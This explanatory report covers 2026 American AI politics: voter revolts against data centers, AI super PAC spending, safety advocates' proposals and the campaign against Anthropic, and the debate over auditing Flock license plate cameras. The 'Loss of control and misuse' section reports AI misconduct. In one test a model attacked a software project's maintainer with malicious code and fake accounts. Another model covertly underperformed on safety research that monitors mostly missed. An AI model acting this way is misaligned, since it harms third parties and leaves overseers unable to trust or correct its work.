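| Advisory vote on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rule that does not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Conditions on a data center seeking a tax break | 1 | 87% |

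*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so the towns that voted tended to be places where opponents had already organized rather than typical towns. But exit polls suggest that other places would have voted the same way. CBS found that 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community, as did 62 percent of Republicans.

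### Electricity, water and AI itself

A town worried about its electricity bills might accept a data center that paid for its own power, while a town opposed to AI would refuse one on any terms. Both motives lead to the same vote against the building, so we can't tell them apart from the ballot results.

In a TrueDot.ai survey of 1,952 registered voters, 23 percent named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, ahead of harms from AI and strain on the grid, both at 15 percent, and water use at 13 percent. OpenAI paid for the survey and has an interest in showing that voters dislike the bills more than the product, but other evidence points the same way. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. In Perry, Ohio, 87 percent of voters backed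 a rule that requires a very large data center to post a bond before it can get a tax break, which restricts the deal but not AI itself.

People also oppose data centers more when they are closer to home. A Stockton University poll found New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on building them nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in the state and 65 percent in their own town. Someone who objected to AI itself would have little reason to care where the data centers were.

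Populists can point to another result from the TrueDot survey. When asked what had affected their vote, 28 percent chose "politicians aren't listening", while 23 percent chose the data centers themselves. The first answer is a complaint about self-rule, which fits the populist argument better than a complaint about water does. But it is not a complaint about AI, since people could make the same complaint about a landfill.

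Wooldridge cites polls in which 66 percent of voters feared AI and 40 percent of Americans feared losing their jobs to technology, up from 28 percent two years earlier. But it is hard to tell how much that fear affected votes in November. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters rated "AI and data centers" as crucial or major to their choice for Congress, but the question combined the two subjects. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) interprets exit polls as showing that data centers were a top issue for most voters. In the same NBC poll, however, 90 percent rated government corruption as crucial or major, and 89 percent gave the cost of living that rating.

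TrueDot also tested how much the form of the question affected the answers. It asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 percent reported any influence. Just 3 percent of the whole sample called data centers their most important issue. Lundry concludes that voters cared mainly about affordability and that data centers were the part of that problem they could see and vote against, which seems the best reading of the results.

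### The midterm campaigns

Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to pause new data centers. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points.

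These wins do not show that data centers decided the races. Democrats also won Senate seats that year in Iowa, Kansas and Maine, which suggests a national swing against the president's party. In Texas, Abbott had told his environmental regulator in September to halt data center permits, so voters were choosing between two critics of data centers, though his opponent had been one for longer. Republicans did see data centers as an electoral danger. A memo from their Senate campaign committee reportedly called them "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

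License plate cameras became a campaign issue more quickly and with less disagreement. In *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target*, Rankin (2026) found candidates of both parties attacking them. Both candidates for governor of Pennsylvania supported a ban. In Michigan, William Lawrence, a democratic socialist running for the House, called the cameras "the most un-American thing I can imagine". His Republican opponent, Tom Barrett, was already co-sponsoring a bill to bar federal agencies from using the cameras and prohibit spending federal money on them.

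In Wisconsin the Republican candidate for governor, Tom Tiffany, promised to pause state funding for Flock cameras, limit data retention and penalize misuse. Democrats then posted a clip from April in which Tiffany said he did not know what Flock cameras were. Republicans in turn called his opponent "Big Brother Crowley" for his past support of police surveillance. When both sides condemn the same cameras, an election cannot measure how much voters care about them, but it does show what politicians think is safe to say. By September 2026, few candidates saw much risk in opposing Flock.

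### What pro-AI money bought

Populists say the AI industry buys the politicians who are supposed to regulate it, and the industry did try to influence them in 2026. AI super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

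The industry is divided, however. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, another AI company. Safety advocates see Public First as an ally, but populists may see it as a second group of owners trying to choose their own regulators.

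AI money did not reliably win elections. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to elect Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the committees were changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash.

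The defeats are easy to exaggerate. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses for industry-backed candidates in the first twelve competitive races to finish, but most of the $250 million came from cryptocurrency companies, which spent the $64 million that failed to stop Brown in Ohio. Most Republicans backed by either AI network, including the pro-regulation one, lost, which again points to a bad year for Republicans.

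A primary avoids that problem because all the candidates belong to one party. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, Leading the Future, the industry's largest network, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another supporter of regulation who had also campaigned on AI safety.

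### Culprits and rules

Critics of grievance politics say it names culprits but offers no workable rules. Wooldridge places today's anger in a tradition that includes the Luddites, who smashed more than a thousand machines in Britain between 1811 and 1817, and the American populists of the late nineteenth century, who attacked the "robber barons". He says some people who have lost control over their lives look for someone to blame, and he warns that resentment can turn violent.

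The 2026 record gives this criticism some support. Voters were much more willing to reject data centers than to adopt procedures for evaluating them. Candidates found it easier to oppose the cameras, which the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico said had "no place in Texas", than to explain how police should look for stolen cars without them. Winsor interviewed five Democratic strategists and pollsters, who complained that their party had no recognizable program on AI. Common Dreams' *Wanted* (2026) called for an organized movement against the "AI oligarchs", which implies that none yet existed.

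Populists reply that rules are worth little while the companies bound by them can pay to weaken or override them. Leading the Future's support for a national rulebook that cancels state laws is a fair example. Populists would name the owners first because they think this builds the public pressure that rules need. Winsor cites a Navigator Research poll in which 65 percent of voters in battleground areas agreed that AI executives belong to a "corrupt elite". The poll statement also included claims that the executives sell addictive products and manipulate politics, so some respondents may have agreed with only part of it.

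Populists can also deny that they lack rules. Several Ohio towns banned data centers above 25 megawatts, a rule that is easier to enforce than a duty to audit software. Populists' historical record is also better than Wooldridge suggests. The Populist Party's platform of 1892 demanded a graduated income tax and endorsed the direct election of senators, and both entered the US Constitution in 1913. The platform also commended the initiative and referendum, which let citizens put laws to a vote, as Wilmington's residents did.

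The reply is stronger on data centers than on AI. A size limit restricts a building, but the company can still run the same model from another county. Hinojosa's moratorium in Texas is meant to last until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, which the legislature could do in a session that ends in mid-2027. None of those laws would govern what the AI inside the buildings may do.

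## Safety advocates: binding limits on the most advanced AI

Safety advocates want laws on what AI systems may do, which laws on a data center's water and electricity do not settle. They worry less about how a police department uses today's software than about a few companies building systems that nobody can control, or that could help a small group kill huge numbers of people. Many are researchers, and some used to work for the companies. They want binding limits because they expect companies to break voluntary promises when a competitor pulls ahead.

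The companies say they share much of this fear. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### Loss of control and misuse

Engineers train a frontier model on large amounts of data and reward good results rather than writing its behavior line by line, so it can pick up habits and aims that nobody intended. These unintended habits and aims matter more when a company runs the model as an agent, which carries out long tasks by itself with access to the internet and other software. Many advocates are most afraid of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. People would check less of the work in each round, and a flaw in one system could pass to the next.

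Some of the evidence comes from tests that went wrong. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 live internet access with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no resulting harm. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so their better behavior may not carry over to real use.

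When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported concerns that its misbehavior would be harder to monitor. Two months later, OpenAI found that the model had been doing worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when researchers presented the work as safety research and about 16 percent when they presented it as research on making AI more capable. OpenAI linked the gap to the model's ethical doubts about some of the tasks and said that an open refusal would often have been right. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior. The gap is small and the company found it without outside help, but supervisors cannot correct objections that a model hides from them.

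The other main fear is that people will use a model to cause mass harm, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking essential services. Anthropic tests its models for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity. The British test is also relevant to this fear, because a model that attacks a software project on its own could do the same for a criminal if someone removed its safeguards.

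Neither incident came close to a catastrophe, but advocates argue that the reason may not last. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misbehavior was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of the company's safeguards or training. More capable models would weaken that reassurance unless the safeguards also improved.

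### What they want governments to do

Outside testing before release is the mildest of the advocates' demands. A company would give a new model to independent evaluators, who would try to get its help with dangerous tasks and look for signs of deception. A regulator could then delay the release. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute do some of this work, but they depend on the companies' cooperation. Testing before release also misses any model used only inside a company, and recursive self-improvement would probably begin with such a model. Some advocates therefore want evaluators to work inside the companies.

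Licensing would move the check earlier. A company would need permission to train a model above a certain size, which regulators would usually measure by the number of calculations used in training. Regulators could attach conditions, such as protecting the model against theft, and withdraw the license if the company broke them. The number of calculations is easy to define but only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with fewer. Critics also suspect that licenses would protect the largest companies from competitors that cannot afford the paperwork.

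A power to halt training would let a regulator stop a project already under way. The regulator would have to know that the project existed, so companies would need to report large training runs. Everyone would also need to agree in advance on the warning signs that justify a halt. The nearest thing today is a policy that a company writes for itself and can change, such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which sets out when the company should slow down or add safeguards.

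One objection to all these national rules is that a country that slows down will fall behind one that does not. Advocates therefore want an international agreement. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized chips in large data centers, so inspectors could in principle count the chips and check how companies use them. The British politician Darren Jones has called for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, but he rejects a ban on innovation. Anthropic has suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). A company that sets those conditions can publicly support a slowdown for years while continuing its own development at the same pace.

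Other advocates want to stop development first and then negotiate the terms for resuming it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The laboratories ignored it. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the ban would not be lifted until scientists broadly agreed that development could proceed safely and controllably, and there was "strong public buy-in". The second condition would prevent experts from ending the ban by themselves, which brings the proposal close to the populists' argument from consent.

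The main groups combine these measures in different ways.

| Group | What it asks for | How it campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Priority for extinction risk, and legal duties to test models and be able to shut them down | Research, expert statements, support for bills |
| Future of Life Institute | A ban on superintelligence until its two conditions hold | Open letters, lobbying |
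| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence, with licenses for powerful systems short of it | Briefings for lawmakers, messages from their constituents |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | An international halt, which inspectors would enforce by tracking AI chips | Books, research, draft treaty terms |
| PauseAI | A treaty to pause training of the most powerful general systems | Protests, local volunteer groups |

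A group that wants a ban can still support testing in the meantime, much as the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports requiring warrants for license plate searches while it works to remove the cameras. The groups differ mostly over whether anyone yet knows how to build superintelligence safely. Testing and licensing make sense if careful engineering can find and fix the dangers. If it can't, licensing would not prevent a disaster.

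### Experts or public pressure

Advocates also disagree about how to get these measures into law. Some prefer to work through experts, laboratories and officials. They argue that good rules for frontier AI are highly technical, and that outsiders cannot write or enforce them without access that only the companies can give. They fear that a mass movement would demand crude measures that fail to address the danger, and that it would tie the issue to one party, whose opponents would then repeal the rules.

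The November votes on data centers, in which bans did far better than procedural rules, support the worry about crude measures. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) supports the worry about partisanship. It describes a wave of online attacks that followed an Anthropic researcher's widely read resignation in September. The attackers accused people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign for left-wing or "globalist" causes, or of helping OpenAI and Anthropic entrench their power. Johnston, an advocate who leads a watchdog group, found that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying the accusations, which had influenced several politicians and the White House. He concedes that well-funded groups do promote the message about AI risk. The timing suggests that publicity invites partisan attack. But the attackers also targeted former employees and expert organizations,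 so avoiding street protest would not have spared them.

Working with the laboratories has produced some results. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Britain set up its testing institute later that year. In 2025 California passed a law, informed by an expert panel, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 AI workers, nearly half of them from Anthropic, backed an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among them, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*.

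Advocates of public pressure reply that none of this has forced a company to stop anything. They think more expert advice will not change what the laboratories do, because the laboratories already understand the danger. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation set off the September backlash, argued from experience that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes. If he is right about Anthropic, only a rule that also binds its rivals would free it to slow down, and politicians rarely impose such a rule on a rich industry unless voters demand it.

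Their best example is SB 1047, California's first attempt at an AI safety law. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and to be able to shut a model down. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill, the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and the legislature passed it in 2024. Large technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law California passed the next year demanded much less. The example is not conclusive, because Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and could create a false sense of security, and an insider could take this as proof that the drafting needed more work.

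The mass movement has a short record, and few people have taken to the streets, although Coxon's resignation brought a surge of public attention and the heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown around the same time. More than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Michaël Trazzi, who organized another march past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, claimed that it was the largest AI safety protest in American history, Futurism reported. One of the marchers had earlier spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic, but the company continued building models. By its organizers' count, far more people registered for DeFlock's week of action against license plate cameras.

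So far neither strategy has produced a binding limit on how capable a model may become, though members of Congress have proposed several bills. In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits went to court instead, suing OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and uses the executives' warnings as evidence.

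### The statement against Anthropic

Anthropic was the insiders' best hope. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, largely because they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly, and it recruited many of its first staff from the safety movement. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls the company "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

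In *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) reports that the statement's organizers accuse Anthropic of warning against recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a strength. They also accuse it of weakening its responsible scaling policy in February, by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills. They admit that its rivals are racing too, but single out Anthropic because, they say, it uses a reputation for safety to win money and influence.

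The heads of all five groups in the table signed, so advocates who disagree about testing, treaties and pauses now share a distrust of Anthropic. PauseAI already distrusted the company. The Center for AI Safety has moved further, since Amodei signed its statement in 2023. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

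The breadth of the list also limits what it shows about support for regulation. The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The signers agreed to condemn Anthropic despite their different aims, but the statement proposes no law, and many of them would oppose a pause. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, has also advised Anthropic's competitor xAI, which gives Anthropic's defenders a reason to question why the company was singled out.

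Anthropic has defended its record in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to create "a race to the top on safety", with AI companies competing to be careful, and that it remained true to its vision. At the stock exchange, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In September, the company had claimed some of the industry's strongest safeguards and cited its responsible scaling policy as proof, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Citing the policy does not address the organizers' charge that it no longer commits Anthropic to pause on its own.

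Anthropic gave a more specific answer on lobbying in October, after someone leaked a federal bill it had drafted. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said that lawmakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals in legal form, and that the draft left out some measures it wants passed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people treat a circulated bill as a request, so a weak draft lowers what Congress will consider. The draft would also have preempted many state laws.

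Nate Soares, MIRI's president, goes beyond the charges in the statement he signed. Writing as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he examines the claim that the company cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. He is unsure whether that could justify building something that threatens everyone's life. But he argues that anyone who builds it has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and that Anthropic has not met that duty.

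Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic can be the best of the existing companies and still not be good enough. He credits it with bold stands that required real sacrifice. He thinks its approach could work if safety mainly requires careful operations and people who care about the outcome. If the technical problems are much more fundamental, he thinks the outlook is grim whichever company leads.

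## Defenders: keep the tools and put them under rules

Police chiefs, city officials and vendors argue that using a risky technology carefully is better than giving it up. Most defenders of license plate cameras accept that some officers have abused them. But they say the cameras help police solve crimes and find missing people, the software records how officers use it, and a town that removes its cameras to stop the abuse also loses the benefits. Some researchers agree with much of this but want stricter rules than most police departments have.

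### Austin after the cameras

Austin, Texas, ended its contract for Flock license plate readers in June 2025 because of privacy concerns. In May 2026, police say, three teenagers shot four people across 12 crime scenes, which led to a 24-hour search and a shelter-in-place order for South Austin. Police in nearby Manor, which still had cameras, found the suspects' stolen car about 45 minutes after Austin asked them to look for it, according to Axios' *Austin mayor backs license plate readers after shootings* (2026). Mayor Kirk Watson then said Austin should get license plate readers again. He argued that police needed them to keep people safe, and that the council could now approve them because in February it had passed the TRUST Act, which regulates police surveillance technology.

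The case is good evidence that the cameras can find a car quickly, but weaker evidence that removing them prolonged the search. The 45 minutes began when Manor received the request, and Austin might have been able to ask sooner. The head of Austin's police union said investigators "lost critical hours", but the police chief, Lisa Davis, said only that the cameras "could have helped".

Austin's police also kept using the technology after the city gave it up. The radio station KUT found that they had searched data from neighboring agencies. Austin's own system had deleted data after seven days and was audited every quarter, but the neighbors set their own rules. Defenders can fairly say that the council lost control of a tool its police still used, although the council could also have restricted searches of outside data. Manor's police chief has since ended that town's Flock program, KEDT (2026)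 reported in September.

### What Flock and its customers count

Flock says it aided about 1 million investigations and helped find about 10,000 missing people in 2025. Both estimates rely on a customer survey described in Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026). Nearly 700 police agencies responded, some with their own counts and the others with estimates of the share of solved cases in which Flock had helped. The company weighted 307 of these estimates with FBI crime data and concluded that Flock helped with about one in five solved cases. It applied this rate to all its customers, then added cases in which Flock had only provided a lead or one department had helped another. The company calls the results "directional estimates rather than audited totals".

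Police who chose the system may overrate it, and they might have solved many of the same cases without it. Langley, Flock's chief executive, also overstated the company's claim when he wrote in August of "more than one million crimes solved annually". The survey supports a figure of about 1 million investigations aided.

The figure for missing people looks high next to two cities' own records. The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* reports that Flock helped the North Carolina city find seven missing people in about a year and a half. It also credits the cameras with helping to recover 154 stolen vehicles and clear 244 cases, at a cost of about $75,000 a year. Austin's cameras helped find one missing or endangered person in nine months. Both cities are much larger than most Flock customers, so if their results were typical, the national total would probably be well below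 10,000.

Austin's results are unusually well documented because the council required an audit. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report* (2025) covers March to December 2024, when the police estimated that their cameras had scanned plates 75 million times. Those scans led to 165 arrests, or about one for every 455,000 scans. The auditors reviewed all 286 forms officers had filled in about stops and found no unjustified stops. That is a better record than many other cities have, though the auditors relied largely on the officers' own accounts.

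### Whether the cameras reduce crime

Counts like these can't show how many crimes police would have solved without the cameras. To estimate that, researchers have to compare places or periods with and without them. The only two randomized experiments are more than ten years old and tested plate readers on patrol cars. In one, police sent the cars to 15 of 30 crime hot spots, and the patrols had no detectable effect on car theft. In the other, described in *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona*, officers with readers scanned eight times as many plates as officers who checked by hand, recovered more stolen cars and made more arrests. But theft was lower two weeks after a special unit had checked plates by hand, and not after the same unit had used readers.

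Fixed cameras watch a road all day, so they may work better. Koper and Lum (2019), in *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, studied a city that had installed nearly 100 of them. Police there solved more car thefts and robberies afterward, but the improvement was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other factors.

Shjarback and Sarkos (2025), in *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR)*, studied Atlantic City, New Jersey, which is on a barrier island, so police could put cameras on every road in and out. Shootings, car thefts and property crime fell after the expansion, but violent crime as a whole did not. The Reason Foundation points out that the city began another crime program in the same month, which makes it impossible to separate the effects of the two.

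The best evidence so far comes from a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers, who summarized it in City Journal. They compared 216 police agencies that had installed fixed readers with about 1,800 others of similar size. In the year after the cameras started working, car thefts fell about 11 percent relative to the comparison group. Other property crime did not fall as much, so a general drop in crime is an unlikely explanation. The share of car thefts police solved rose about 16 percent, but the rise began before the cameras were on. Police typically recovered stolen cars about six hours sooner but did not recover a larger share of them. Flock Safety supplied the installation records and says in *Independent Study* (2026) that it did not fund the research or influence the findings.

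The early rise in solved cases also weakens the finding on thefts. Mourtgos and Adams explain that departments often buy cameras as part of a broader push against car theft. Such a push could reduce car theft without affecting burglary, so the comparison with other property crime does not rule out the push as the cause. The fall in car thefts was also largest in the places with the most car theft, which may mean that cameras help most there or that thefts were returning to normal after an unusual peak.

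An 11 percent reduction in car theft is therefore plausible but not certain. The paper did not examine violent crime, and none of these studies tested whether the cameras find missing people. Defenders mention these benefits most often, but the evidence for them is mainly individual cases and the company's survey.

### Whether software is easier to audit than people

Flock contrasts "subjective policing" with "objective policing", and the academic argument for automation makes a similar distinction. An officer who drives past a former partner's house may leave no record, but one who looks up the partner's car leaves a name, a time and a stated reason. An auditor can also test software in ways that are impossible with a person, such as running the same photograph through a plate reader again with one detail changed, or measuring errors across thousands of plates. When an officer explains why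 he stopped one driver and not another, he may give a reason he thought of later, and nobody can replay the decision to check.

Misuse of police data is also much older than Flock. Mourtgos and Adams cite a 2016 Associated Press count of more than 325 cases over three years in which police agencies fired, suspended or forced out people for misusing confidential databases. In 2013 Minnesota's legislative auditor found that more than half of the state's 11,000 users of police databases had made searches that suggested misuse. The auditor could look for suspicious searches only because the system had recorded them.

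Flock's newer tool, Audit Assistance, looks for such patterns automatically. The sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited it with exposing three deputies whom his office arrested in August for allegedly tracking people they knew (Kantra, 2026). The tool can also flag an officer who searches for one plate under several case numbers, which partly answers the objection that officers can make up a case number.

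The auditability argument holds only if, among other conditions, officers record useful reasons for their searches, and many logs lack them. In one Missouri city, Mourtgos and Adams write, 85 percent of searches had a one-word explanation and fewer than 3 percent had a link to a criminal case. 404 Media reported that police in several states were advised to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons because the public could request the logs. In Los Angeles, officers type case details into a free-form box, which the LAPD Office of the Inspector General says makes misuse much harder to find. The department searched its logs for "immigration" and "ICE" in July 2025 and found neither term, but this check would miss immigration searches that officers described in other words.

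Logs also need independent reviewers. In 2020 California's state auditor examined four agencies and found that none had ever audited any searches. Los Angeles police policy calls for periodic audits, but the department's audit division has issued only one report, in 2022. Internal auditors can also abuse the system. In July 2026 prosecutors charged a Milwaukee detective over 20 searches he had logged as "test" or "training". He had been investigating a colleague's misuse of the same system.

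The third condition is access for outsiders, which is hardest to meet when police share data across thousands of agencies. Bluffton, South Carolina, audits its own officers' searches but cannot audit those of outside agencies, according to DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026). In Dallas, outside agencies ran more than 10.3 million searches that included the city's cameras in 2025, or about 28,000 a day, according to a Dallas Morning News analysis in *Poll: Would Flock Camera Limits Hurt Law Enforcement?*. Dallas police ran about 800,000.

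Flock has made this condition harder to meet. Since December 11, 2025, a town's logs of outside searches of its cameras have omitted officers' names and the plates they looked up, according to a police reply quoted in HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. The reply said this protects officers and active investigations. But one Georgia police chief ran his former girlfriend's plates roughly 600 times, and a town could not spot that pattern in logs that omit both names and plates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Flock also refuses to disclose how Audit Assistance identifies abnormal searches, because the details could help abusers avoid it. That concern is reasonable, but Flock could let an independent auditor test the tool in confidence.

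Software is easier to audit than people when these conditions are met, but few police departments meet them all. Outside audits have found violations that internal ones missed or never looked for. In 2025, a sample audit by the Illinois secretary of state found that Flock data had reached immigration agents in violation of state law. Mourtgos and Adams want the law to require regular outside audits of plate readers. They note that the FBI already audits police use of its databases and can cut off agencies that break the rules.

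### What each rule prevents

Defenders who want rules usually propose several, because each prevents a different kind of abuse and has its own weakness.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Case number for every search | Casual or personal searches with no recorded link to an investigation | An officer can enter a real but unrelated number |
| Short retention | Reconstructing a driver's movements over weeks or months | Recent trips, and data that police save as evidence |
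| Automatic misuse detection | Repeated searches for the same person | A single improper search, or a supervisor who ignores the warning |
| Warrant for stored data | Searches without good reason, in a judge's view | Mistaken alerts on wanted cars, which need no search |
| Limits on sharing | Searches by agencies that follow different laws | An approved agency that searches as a favor to another |
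| Public ownership of data | The vendor selling or reusing the data | Contract terms that give the vendor broad rights anyway |
| Outside audits | Departments overlooking their own misuse | Anything the log does not record accurately |

Some rules reduce the need for others. Mourtgos and Adams argue that short retention leaves less data to misuse, while tight limits on who can search it make longer retention safer. In a National Policing Institute survey, respondents chose outside audits more often than any other safeguard, according to Police1's *Survey*.

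The defenders disagree about warrants. Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, defended Flock in The Atlantic and proposed a 30-day limit on keeping data, supervisor approval and penalties for misuse. He is skeptical that police need a warrant to search photographs taken in public, and asks how many cameras a city must have before a search counts as tracking. The Reason Foundation replies that the police would enforce all of Lehman's rules themselves, whereas a warrant requires a judge's approval.

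The foundation points to a model law from the Institute for Justice that would require police to get a warrant to see where a car had been more than 24 hours earlier. The law exempts stolen cars and emergencies, so police could still use the cameras without a warrant where the evidence of a benefit is strongest. The Supreme Court strengthened the case for warrants in 2026, when it ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that collecting the locations of all phones in an area is a Fourth Amendment search. It has not decided whether the same reasoning applies to license plate readers.

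Limits on sharing can be built into the software. In a notice published by Palo Alto, Flock Safety told California agencies that they can no longer share data with federal or out-of-state agencies, even by mistake, and that its system blocks searches whose stated reasons contain terms about immigration or reproductive health care. Unlike the sharing block, the word filter depends on users giving their real reasons for a search.

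Public ownership of data can mean little under Flock's standard contract terms. Austin's auditors also warned that the city's contract let Flock keep data with personal information removed but did not define that term, so other agencies might later use the data to identify drivers.

### Flock's August 2026 changes

Flock adopted versions of several of these rules on August 13, 2026, after months of criticism. Alongside the seven-day default, it introduced an "Evidence Mode" that lets detectives keep particular records longer. Langley wrote that more than 90 percent of searches without a full plate number happen within a week. The ACLU quotes Flock as saying that roughly 90 percent of all searches did, which would be a stronger reason to delete data sooner.

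By the end of 2026, Flock will require police customers to use Audit Assistance and to enter a case code for every search. About a third had adopted Audit Assistance voluntarily. Officers can skip the code in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review. The system will also lock out users whose searches look abnormal until an administrator has reviewed them. Cities will be able to limit other agencies' searches of their cameras to certain offenses, such as car theft, and to block searches related to immigration enforcement. Flock also hired the security firm Bishop Fox to look for weaknesses in its products and set up a way for outside researchers to report them.

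Requiring case codes and misuse detection is an improvement, because careless departments could previously leave both turned off. But existing customers can keep their old retention periods, and police administrators will still review their own officers' searches. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* notes that many of the changes depend on customers enforcing them. The Institute for Justice called the changes "window dressing" and said that understaffed auditors in Norfolk, Virginia, could not review searches effectively. DeFlock rejected anything short of removal.

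Flock did not require warrants or outside audits of police searches, and the Bishop Fox review covers the product's security, not how officers use it. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) asks what would stop the company from reversing the changes. A city could write them into its contract, and a state could require them of every vendor by law.

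## What people distrust: the machine, its operators or its owners

Flock's August changes respond to residents who worry that officers search the cameras' records for bad reasons. Residents who think the software makes too many mistakes would want a more accurate system or a person checking its results. Those who distrust Flock itself would want the city to own the data or end the contract. Polls and experiments give some idea of how common each view is, and show that many people also object that the cameras record everyone, including people not suspected of a crime.

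### Unease about AI in general

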